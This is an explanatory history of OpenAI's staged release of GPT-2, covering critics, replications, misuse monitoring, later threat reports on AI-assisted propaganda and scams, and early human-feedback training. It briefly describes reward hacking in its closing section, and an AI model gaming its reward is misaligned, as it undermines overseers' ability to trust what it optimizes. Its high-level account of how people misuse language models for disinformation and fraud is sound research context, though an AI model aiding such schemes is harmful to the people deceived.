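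Press coverage dropped most of this caution. The World Economic Forum ran the headline *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release* (2019). OpenAI did not use the words "too dangerous" in its announcement or in its posts about the August and November releases.

OpenAI helped create the attention around GPT-2. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* quotes the language researcher Matt Gardner complaining that OpenAI had given journalists early access under an embargo, while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. A few days earlier, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had written that the company wanted a conversation about who should assess such risks, and how.

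### The reasoning inside the laboratory

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, gives a fuller account of OpenAI's motives. A senior member of the company, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled that staff spent much of 2018 trying out the model as it improved. Some people urged Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was generating fake stories about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and posting them for colleagues, who grew more worried.

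Cameron also described the decision as symbolic, because AI was advancing quickly and a field that had never practised holding anything back would not be ready to do so when it mattered. OpenAI's staff also expected Google to release similar systems in the normal way, and they wanted to raise the subject of risk first. In January 2019, a post by Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting potential uses of a new language model.

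Cameron was speaking afterwards and may have remembered the reasoning as tidier than it was. But Cameron's account fits the announcement, in which OpenAI quoted its Charter on publishing less and asked for a debate about publication.

### The objections

A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Many thought that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract publicity. One researcher joked that the model must be dangerous now, because its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was 0.8 lower than the previous record (17.48 against 18.3). GPT-2 had improved much more on another set of Wikipedia articles, where it lowered the record from 39.14 to 18.34. Neither figure measures how useful the model's text would be to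 a forger.

Shevlane explains why the two sides found this hard to settle. AI research moves in small steps spread over many papers, so a laboratory can rarely show that a danger first appeared with one particular model. A laboratory that warns of a powerful new ability is also claiming credit for it. University researchers already felt that company laboratories took more than their share of credit, and many heard OpenAI's warning as a boast.

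The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) worried about the precedent of withholding a model. Companies already had commercial reasons to keep their data and code private, and the expectation of openness was one of the few pressures on them to publish. EFF feared that if withholding became respectable, there would be fewer publications and something like an arms race between large firms. According to CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, a short retrospective from a Georgetown University research centre, people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

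### Release in stages

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and did not say that larger versions would follow. In May it announced "staged release", in which a developer publishes a family of models from smallest to largest and uses the time between releases to study how people use each one and what the next might make possible. In a later report, OpenAI described the February release as the first stage of this process, although it had not announced the process until May.

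| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Outputs from all four models, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the release, model for a legal agreement |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | RoBERTa detector, updated report |

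OpenAI said that before the May release it had considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human work that took, and how soon others were likely to publish something similar. It also looked at evidence of misuse and at the demand for good uses. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full model, and thought many others could already train one like it. It gave no weights or thresholds for these factors, and said it was still uncertain about some of them.

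Staged release assumes that experience with a small model is informative about a larger one. This holds well for some questions, such as what kinds of bias to look for. It is less reliable for misuse, since a spammer who finds the small model's text too incoherent to use may still want the larger one. A few months with little sign of misuse after February were therefore better evidence about the 124-million-parameter model than about the full GPT-2. To learn about the larger versions before releasing them, OpenAI had to let some outsiders use them.

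### Four partners and a contract

OpenAI chose four university groups to study GPT-2. Cornell studied whether readers would believe the model's news stories, and the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with it. A group at the University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after the model was fine-tuned.

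Some partners received the model itself, and others received a secure interface for sampling from it. Solaiman and colleagues summarise the contract, which OpenAI published in generic form so that other laboratories could adapt it. The licence was free but covered only internal research, for uses OpenAI approved. Partners could not pass the model on or sell its services. They had to report progress every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. They needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. A partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited".

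Such terms make sense for a model that its owner does not want leaked. They also meant that people investigating the dangers of OpenAI's product needed OpenAI's permission to publish. The summary mentions no outside party who could settle a dispute over what counts as a safety ground.

The larger difficulty was that four groups could do little compared with the hundreds that would have studied an open model. Some of those left out worked independently. Rowan Zellers, the lead developer of the news-writing model Grover, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his team only a demonstration version of the second- or third-largest model, with no way to change how it sampled text. Detection depends heavily on the sampling method, so this ruled out much of what the team wanted to test, and they built their own model. OpenAI's staff also felt the shortage of research. Cameron remembered a colleague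 pointing out in April that they had nowhere near enough to make good decisions.

### Who might misuse it, and what OpenAI could see

OpenAI also looked for signs of misuse. Its researchers monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and they consulted security specialists and officials in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues sort possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. The top tier is advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that work for governments.

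| Tier | What they might do | What OpenAI found by November |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill, few resources | Provoke a model into offensive output, as Tay's users did | Some talk of misuse, little technical understanding |
| Moderate programming skill | Build spambots or tools for writing fake news | Talk of spam and phishing, but no sign of code for it |
| Advanced persistent threats | Run long campaigns of disinformation | Very little, because such groups are hard to observe |

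Talk of misusing GPT-2 had died down by the middle of May. OpenAI attributed the talk to the press coverage in February, which suggests that the announcement itself drew some would-be abusers to the subject. Only a few people stated explicit plans to misuse the model, and none of those OpenAI followed up seemed able to carry them out. In the middle tier, programmers had built and shared tools that connected GPT-2 to the chat service Discord and to Reddit. These tools had harmless uses, but some malicious groups organised on the same sites. OpenAI judged that turning such tools into a working system for abuse would take a long time. By November it thought the threat from the lower two tiers was less immediate than it had believed in February.

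The monitoring provided almost no evidence about the top tier, because a government agency that wanted to automate propaganda would not discuss it on a public forum. OpenAI acknowledged this and left such groups mainly to governments and specialist companies, though it hoped its work with Cornell and Middlebury would help with defences. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not say which governments or for what purpose.

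OpenAI expected staged release to affect mainly low- and middle-tier attackers, because a well-funded group could train its own model. Its monitoring had the same limitation, so neither measure did much about the groups that OpenAI considered most likely to have the means and the motive to misuse a language model.

Even below that level, forums are a poor place to look for someone who works alone. Max Weiss, for example, could send machine-written comments to the Medicaid agency without discussing them on any forum.

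Looking ahead, Solaiman and colleagues worried most that someone would build a public service that made it easy to generate convincing messages. Getting GPT-2 to write such messages consistently without a person checking them was still difficult, which gave people a reason to build one. They compared this to an app that had let ordinary users make face-swapped videos, and to a simple program that had let unskilled people join in attacks on websites. They could not predict when a text service would appear.

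### The copies

The value of withholding GPT-2 depended on what other developers did. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, and they had made widely different choices about release.

The Grover team published its smaller generators in late May, along with the training code and detectors of every size. It held back the largest generator, partly because Zellers did not want to "rub people the wrong way", but gave it to researchers who asked by email, after light vetting. Zellers told Shevlane that he searched for the sender's name online and that a university address helped. In September the team released the largest generator to everyone, on the grounds that other large models were already public.

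Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced on 6 June that he had replicated the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already published a model slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2 that OpenAI had released by then. He had never used a transformer before the project, which he estimated took about 200 hours. Google had given him free computing power that he later valued at about $43,000.

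OpenAI arranged a call with Leahy almost at once. Clark told him more about how propagandists might use the model, with examples from Russia's annexation of Crimea, but Leahy was still inclined to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that AI researchers needed to learn to respect each other's caution before they built something dangerous. This persuaded Leahy, who did not want to become known as the first person to break a norm of caution, and on 13 June he announced that he would keep the model private.

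His model was far weaker than he had thought. In his *Addendum*, posted the same day, he blamed mistakes in his evaluation and gave corrected figures. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, his model had a perplexity of 109.47, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2. He doubted that it was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2. He still kept it private, because someone might save time by training it further and because releasing it would undercut his argument. The episode is little evidence of whether a full-strength copy would have done harm, but it shows that OpenAI could persuade a stranger with no obligation to it to cooperate.

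Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their copy of the full-size GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter model and noted that no model of the full size was yet public. The students had adapted Grover's published code, and they estimated that training cost about $50,000. Their copy's perplexity was close to that of the original on most tests. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argue that withholding the model could work only if it was hard to copy, and that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had just copied it. Like Zellers, they thought that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

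In September Salesforce published CTRL, a language model slightly larger than GPT-2. Users could choose the style of its output, and one option was the style of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. This weakened a common argument that GPT-2 was harmless because its output was too hard to control. Salesforce's researchers did not consult OpenAI's policy team, but they did consult the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include companies and research groups. They argued that publication was good for reproducibility and for research on defences, and doubted that researchers could prevent misuse by restraining themselves. They asked users to avoid a list of harms, such as promoting violence, but admitted that the request had no legal force.

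Other companies also held back models. Hugging Face, which was then building a chatbot, promised not to release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 did the same, although it thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news. Nvidia published the code for its 8.3-billion-parameter model but not the trained model, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. The code still made training such a model much easier for anyone with enough of Nvidia's chips.

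Shevlane points out that Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's cloud. Google wanted researchers to use its processors rather than Nvidia's, and papers about large models were good advertising. After the attention Leahy had received, the Google team that gave the Brown students free computing asked them to publish quietly. OpenAI could ask other researchers for restraint, but it had no influence over Google's hardware business, which benefited from every copy.

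### The final release and its recommendations

Once OpenGPT-2 was online, anyone could download a model about as good as the one OpenAI was withholding, but OpenAI waited another eleven weeks to release its own. It explained in November that it had kept to its plan to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process", so the delay in those last weeks served mainly as a demonstration. OpenAI also reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and that Cornell's readers had found the full model's stories only slightly more credible than those of the version already public.

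Opinion remained divided. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, who thought staged release had achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the institute that had helped build Grover, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark answered that laboratories would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

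Solaiman and colleagues drew three recommendations from the experience. One was that AI developers should work with other disciplines to develop principled ways of weighing a release's benefits against its risks, because they had found this very hard to do before publication.

They also wanted better ways to share unreleased models with outside researchers. Negotiating each contract separately was slow, so they suggested vetting researchers once and giving them access to several models, much as some genetics projects do with their data. But adding partners would increase the risk of leaks, and private sharing could put poorer institutions at a disadvantage.

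Finally, they recommended that laboratories talk to each other before publishing. Before February, OpenAI had not known whether or how soon others would release something similar, and afterwards it was largely unable to find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had got. But Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they had tried several times, without success, to contact GPT-2's developers with technical questions.

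The Partnership on AI became the main place for these discussions. In March 2019 it held a dinner with OpenAI at which researchers and managers considered whether company laboratories should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. They did not agree, but one guest, who had recently designed a major laboratory's review process, left wanting to see whether that process should include such a check. In June the two organisations began a project on publication norms to collect questions for researchers to ask themselves before releasing their work. The project was still unfinished when the full GPT-2 came out, and CSET noted that the field ended 2019 without firm rules.

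## Did the feared misuse happen, and was the delay justified?

People have since used language models in all four ways that OpenAI warned of in February 2019: to write misleading news, impersonate others, post abusive or faked material on social media, and send spam and phishing messages. Most of this happened years later, with much stronger models than GPT-2. OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse to expect, but whether that justified a delay of nearly nine months also depends on when the misuse happened, how much of it there was and how much damage it did.

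### The four forecasts

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which since early 2024 has published reports on accounts it banned from its chatbot, ChatGPT. These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but not of how common it is, because they cover only what OpenAI noticed on its own service and chose to describe. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer will not appear in them.

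A clear case of misleading news came in October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes an Iranian operation that used invented journalists. The operation placed almost 100 articles under their names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

OpenAI banned a Russian operation at the same time. It ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, and much of its activity seemed intended to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated it Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to write campaign material, though they did use it to create fake leaked documents. Much of what the centre published appeared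 to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know that they worked for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operation with the highest rating is therefore weak evidence for the danger of synthetic news.

Both operations also involved impersonation. The Russian operators ran their centre through an invented woman called Mia Clark, and claimed to have used an email address that seemed to belong to a regional education authority. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as invented Americans and Chinese immigrants and encouraged an influencer's criticism of the United States. In most of these examples, the operators invented a person rather than imitating a real one, which is easier because nobody can compare the messages with ones the real person wrote.

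The accounts in the June report also generated social media posts and asked ChatGPT for code to automate their logins. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, a summary of the same report, another group of accounts, probably Chinese, generated comments and images that blamed data centres for higher household electricity bills. The method can be very simple, as in Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*, which shows six posts on X, from six accounts, that match a batch of comments generated by one ChatGPT user. That February 2026 case file also covers state-linked harassment.

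Fraud looks most like what security specialists had expected. The 2018 *Malicious Use* report predicted that AI would let attackers write tailored messages in languages they did not speak well. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and "less obviously non-native". One network approached American men in their forties who worked in medicine by replying to their social media posts about golf. Other cases included romance scams and fake legal services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) had already described deceptive job schemes, a scam probably from Cambodia that offered victims paid online tasks, and comment spam that seemed to come from the Philippines.

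None of this shows how many more people fell for the messages. To find out, researchers would need to send similar people messages written with and without a model, and compare the results. Seymour and Tully's 2016 phishing trial shows why the comparison matters, because their tool was faster but did not get more clicks per message. The same caution applies to propaganda, since readers in the Cornell experiments with GPT-2 could find a story credible and still barely change their views on policy.

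The reports do agree on how offenders use AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that they mostly added it to their existing methods, for example to help a scam network work faster and with fewer errors. The 2026 edition adds that they typically combined AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used several companies' models for different parts of the job.

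### What OpenAI had not expected

OpenAI could first observe misuse closely after June 2020, when it began to let developers use GPT-3 through an online interface that it could monitor. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model. OpenAI had prepared for disinformation, but its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) acknowledges that these users often had other aims, such as promoting dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies with the model.

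OpenAI capped how much GPT-3 could write at once because earlier influence campaigns had involved people writing long misleading articles. A trial with longer texts suggested that the caps had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI later came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater risk, whereas much of the research on GPT-2 and Grover had concentrated on whole news articles.

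The 2022 post gives no figures for how common each kind of misuse was. It also covers only people willing to use a service that OpenAI could monitor. A careful propagandist had good reason to avoid that service, especially since anyone could by then download GPT-2 and run it unobserved.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, returned to the forecasts in *Import AI 375* in 2024. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with "significantly better AI systems that came out far later". He thought the misuse had so far mattered less than he had expected. The most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed as malicious, was filling the web with low-grade text to make money.

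Clark blamed the bad timing on how he and his colleagues had imagined an attacker. They had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but very few organisations have that much skill and money. Misuse became widespread only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for everyone else to use. Clark is a little hard on his former colleagues, because by November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues were already most worried about an easy public service for generating messages. They correctly identified what would make misuse widespread but could not say when such a service would appear.

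The amount of machine-written text on the web is hard to measure, though counting is easier than judging a single text. *AI #106*, a newsletter from March 2025, reports that a large portion of writing now comes from language models, with false alarms of 1 to 3 per cent on text from before ChatGPT. Older text is useful because people wrote nearly all of it, so whatever share a detector flags there is its false-alarm rate. If the detector flags a share $F$ of new texts, a share $f$ of old ones, and catches a share $h$ of machine-written texts, the true machine-written share $s$ is

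$$s = \frac{F - f}{h - f}$$

Suppose a detector flags 20 per cent of new texts and 2 per cent of old ones. If it catches 90 per cent of machine-written texts, about 20 per cent of the new texts are machine-written. If it catches only 60 per cent, the share is about 31 per cent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the detection rate, $h$, which changes with every new model. Even an exact count of machine-written texts would include a great many written for honest purposes, so it could not show how much misuse there is.

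OpenAI therefore predicted the kinds of misuse best, although its list was incomplete, and predicted the timing badly. The scale of misuse is uncertain because threat reports leave out what nobody caught. The record up to 2024 supports Clark's view that OpenAI had overestimated the damage. The Russian operation of 2026 is a reason not to extend that judgement to later models, but generated text played only a limited part in it, so it is weak evidence that the fears about GPT-2 were justified.

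### The case against withholding

Critics in 2019 relied on four premises: that the model was weak, that others could rebuild it, that secrecy prevented researchers from checking OpenAI's claims, and that the announcement was publicity. These premises are largely independent, and some have much better evidence than others.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford language researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, argued that GPT-2 was too weak to be dangerous. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Zhang (2019) pointed out flaws in the model's famous story about unicorns in the Andes. The animals have one distinctive horn in the first sentence and four in the next, and a supposedly new discovery seems to be two centuries old. An absurd prompt also makes absurd sentences easier to forgive. Zhang concluded that a malicious person could not use any of OpenAI's samples directly.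 However, he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. After Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed this out, Zhang added a correction saying that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He pointed out that fake news had never needed to be consistent. He was more worried about astroturfing, in which a company or government fakes public support. This requires thousands of short, varied comments, which a model can write well even if it becomes incoherent after a page.

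In an experiment that October, Max Weiss used the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had published on the first day, to write convincing comments to the Medicaid agency. This showed that Zelikman was right about the danger, since even the smallest model was good enough for at least one of the feared uses. It did not support his remedy, because withholding the larger versions did nothing to prevent that use.

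The premise that others could rebuild GPT-2 was mostly correct. The day after the announcement, Howard estimated the cost from what OpenAI had disclosed about the first GPT, which took eight graphics chips a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 chips. Renting those for a month would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error. A patient person could instead buy eight chips and train the model in ten months for about $20,000. Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months, and the Brown students published theirs after six months.

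Howard therefore thought that withholding the model stopped the wrong people. He saw the most serious threat as a foreign government with an existing disinformation campaign, which $100,000 would not deter. Small organisations that might have worked on defences could not afford that sum. Zelikman conceded that those with most to gain from the model could build their own. Howard also thought that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that it is possible. If so, OpenAI had given away the most useful information when it announced its results.

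Several critics objected that withholding the model hindered outside research. EFF said that OpenAI had published a list of general risks without anything close to a rigorous assessment, and that outsiders could not study those risks without the model. Zhang argued that researchers need to be able to reproduce results in a field full of exaggerated ones. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. OpenAI's four partnerships and published samples met some of these needs, but most researchers still could not study how a forger might fine-tune the larger versions. Clark has since accepted part of the criticism, writing that OpenAI had not run enough experiments to justify each item on its list, and that the study of synthetic news was a helpful exception.

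The charge of publicity-seeking is the least useful of the four. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a 2019 essay about Connor Leahy's decision to keep his copy private, found that "publicity stunt" was the main reaction in the news and on Twitter, but noted that both favour angry responses. OpenAI did get attention, partly because it gave journalists early access. This does not show that the concern was insincere, and Shevlane's interviews suggest that staff were worried. OpenAI's motive also does not affect how dangerous the model was. Zelikman counted the attention as a benefit. He thought a flat refusal to publish would have more force than an offer to publish once better laws were in place, and that such an offer would sound like a threat.

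### When does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

Zhang also made a more general argument for openness, distinguishing destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as forged photographs. He argued that deceptive technologies, unlike bombs, lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that this was possible. Photoshop had done little harm in thirty years because everybody knew that photographs could be altered. Zhang expected people to become sceptical of generated text in the same way.

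Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, two governance researchers at Oxford, doubted that this would work so well. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), they noted that people on both sides of the GPT-2 debate had borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", the term for telling a software company about a flaw before telling the public. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, had first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his team published CTRL, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness, as in security research.

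Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders. The company can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete fix was to replace all the locks, building by building. At the extreme, a design for enriching uranium helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a shelter.

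EFF had also criticised the same analogy. It argued that no company could repair society's vulnerability to fake text, so no fixed delay would make publication safe and the public needed to know about the danger as soon as possible. Shevlane and Dafoe drew nearly the opposite lesson, that publishing helps defenders less where no good repair exists.

In their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, they also ask how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it would spread. The attackers who gain most from publication are skilled enough to use the research but not to produce it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". If $a$ is the chance that an attacker can use a published model and $b$ is the chance that they would have obtained one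 anyway, publication adds about $a(1-b)$. The figures below are invented.

| Attacker | Can use the model ($a$) | Would get one anyway ($b$) | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled troll | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Competent spammer | 80% | 10% | 72% |
| Intelligence agency | 100% | 90% | 10% |

Where the zone lies depends on what a laboratory publishes. A scientific insight helps people who had almost reached it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps people who cannot pay for the computing. OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper at once but withheld the larger models, so it mainly hindered people who lacked either the money or the experience to train one. This partly answers Howard's objection, because even if a foreign government can build its own model, there are many other wrongdoers, and Shevlane and Dafoe think a laboratory should consider them all.

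AI misuse is harder to defend against than a software flaw because it often exploits useful social habits. In 2019 criminals deceived a company by telephone with a synthetic copy of a chief executive's voice. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody would want to remove. Similarly, telling people to distrust what they read may make them distrust true reports too. The Iranian operation of 2026 also suggests a limit to Zhang's argument. By then people in publishing knew that machines could write articles, but publications still accepted work from invented journalists. An editor who knows that text can be synthetic may still not know whether a particular contributor exists.

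Shevlane and Dafoe were also cautious about detectors. The Grover team had found that if a forger discards every article a detector recognises, the remaining articles are harder to catch unless the detector trains on many of them. Large platforms such as Facebook would have to run the detectors, and their many AI researchers could probably make the relevant discoveries without help.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework would have them ignore this argument and ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. That is a sensible way to choose a norm, but a poor way to judge what one laboratory's delay achieved, since the Brown students' copy ended most of the delay's effect in August 2019.

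Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, but they did not claim that GPT-2 was one of them. They also left out other benefits of open science, such as faster progress and outside scrutiny of powerful laboratories, which could outweigh a loss of security.

### The case for waiting

The best reason to wait was that nobody knew what would happen. OpenAI could publish a withheld model later, but it could never recall one that thousands of people had downloaded. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the decision on this ground in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025). He accepted that releasing GPT-2 had done no harm, but thought the concerns looked silly only in hindsight. Critics in 2019 had wanted the whole model released immediately, before anyone understood its effects.

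Time to prepare was another benefit. Howard, who argued for release, compared an unannounced model to a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a software flaw before anyone can fix it. He did not want such surprises to become normal in AI. He expected that releasing the model would bring misuse sooner and that withholding it would leave fewer defences, and he said he did not know which was worse. Zhang would have accepted a short delay for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, provided that OpenAI committed to a release date, which it had not done.

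Zelikman thought that researchers needed to develop expectations about publication before they had a really dangerous model, and that GPT-2 was a "good toy example" to practise on, with some real consequences but little harm if they made mistakes. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, whose members include OpenAI, likewise called the staged release a useful experiment, because the debate had revealed many details that a laboratory has to get right.

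One weakness of the argument that withholding GPT-2 was useful practice is that people may ignore the next alarm if this one was false. The argument also works only if later laboratories face a similar choice. GPT-2 was cheap enough for two students to copy, and practice in withholding such a model is of little use for one that only a few companies can afford to build.

### Did withholding encourage copies?

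Clark came to suspect that delaying GPT-2's release had backfired. He thought people saw OpenAI break a norm and wanted to correct it, and he named CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover as results. He wrote that there would probably have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply published the model.

This fits the Brown students best, since they set out to show that anyone could do what they had done. It fits Grover less well, because its developers wanted a model for studying fake news, though they too might have managed with GPT-2 if OpenAI had given them proper access. Nvidia and Microsoft later built larger models for their own reasons, while Hugging Face and AI21 followed OpenAI's example and held theirs back. If OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 in February, nobody would have needed a copy, but just as many people would have had a powerful model, because everyone could have had the original six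 months sooner.

Clark's point about cost is stronger. He started from a public estimate that GPT-2 cost $50,000 to train in 2019, put the 2024 cost at $250, and doubled both figures to be safe. By this estimate, the cost fell from $100,000 to $500 in five years, a factor of 200. A laboratory could therefore delay the spread of models like GPT-2 through secrecy, but could not prevent it.

He concluded from this that people who correctly forecast the uses of AI may still be badly wrong about when those uses will arrive and how much they will matter, so he had become wary of strict policies that rest on one confident prediction. He was sceptical of licences for AI developers and of new powers that governments would be unlikely to give back. He still supported one proposal from the 2019 announcement, that governments should track what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

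### The dispute of 2025

OpenAI gave its own explanation the following year in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. A laboratory could then practise for it only by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI wrote that it had done this with GPT-2. It now expected steady progress, so it believed the way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from how people used it. It calls this approach iterative deployment.

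Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and Brundage said none of this had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He feared that the company's new account would make every concern look alarmist until someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and he called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

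The record supports Brundage on the question of the leap. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by the risk of misuse and the need for a debate about publication. Clark recalled that when he and his colleagues looked at GPT-2, they saw all the successors they could build by making it larger, so they expected continuous progress. But Brundage's account makes events seem more orderly than they were. In February the EFF could fairly complain that there was no date or plan for publishing the rest, and OpenAI did not announce a staged release until May. OpenAI is also right that practice was part of the motive, since the senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron described the decision as partly symbolic.

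Mowshowitz added a distinction that both sides had missed. OpenAI can withdraw a model offered through its own service if something goes wrong, but each stage of the GPT-2 release was permanent. A laboratory that learns by publishing models for download therefore has reason to move more slowly than one that learns by running a service, even if their models are equally capable.

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. GPT-2 suited the method well by that standard, because each version was two to three times the size of the one before. But GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

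Internal OpenAI messages from early 2019 could settle the argument about motives. They would show whether staff already meant to publish the larger versions of GPT-2, and whether they thought of the model as practice for a sudden leap in capability.

Researchers could still investigate whether the caution was excessive. Only OpenAI and its chosen testers had any version of GPT-2 before 14 February 2019, and the full model was not public until 5 November. Researchers could train a detector on the model's output and run it over archived reviews, comments and posts from before February and after November. The share of text flagged in the earlier period would give the false-alarm rate. A clear rise in the later period would suggest that OpenAI had been withholding something people wanted to misuse. No rise would support the critics only weakly, because detectors miss much of the text from fine-tuned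 models.

Even if immediate release would have caused no serious harm, that would not prove that the decision to delay was wrong when OpenAI made it. If the chance of serious harm had been one in fifty, the most likely result of immediate release would still have been no serious harm. Judging the decision fairly requires knowing what OpenAI could have found out beforehand. The company had been trying out the model for much of 2018. It could have arranged the Cornell tests on readers and the Middlebury work on extremist text before the announcement, which would have given it measurements to weigh against the drawbacks of delay.

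## Could human feedback make a language model behave better?

While OpenAI was deciding who should have access to GPT-2, some of its researchers were trying to change what the model wrote. They trained it on people's choices between pieces of text and published the results in September 2019. The training worked well for style but badly for summaries. During one run, a programming error produced a model that wrote the kind of text labellers had been told to rate lowest. The method came from work on video games and simulated robots. Safety researchers wanted to apply it to language because their longer-term plans for supervising AI depended on machines that could talk with people.

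### From backflips to conversation

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Scrambling an egg has no such score, and a program trained on a rough substitute may exploit its loopholes, a problem Amodei and colleagues had called reward hacking in 2016. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had the program learn its reward from people instead.

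The team, from OpenAI and Google's London laboratory DeepMind, showed a person two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network called a reward model learned to give the clips scores that predicted these choices. As with chess ratings, a larger gap between two scores made the result more predictable. A clip that scored one point more than the other had a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and a three-point lead raised the chance to 95 per cent. The program controlling the robot then trained to raise its score.

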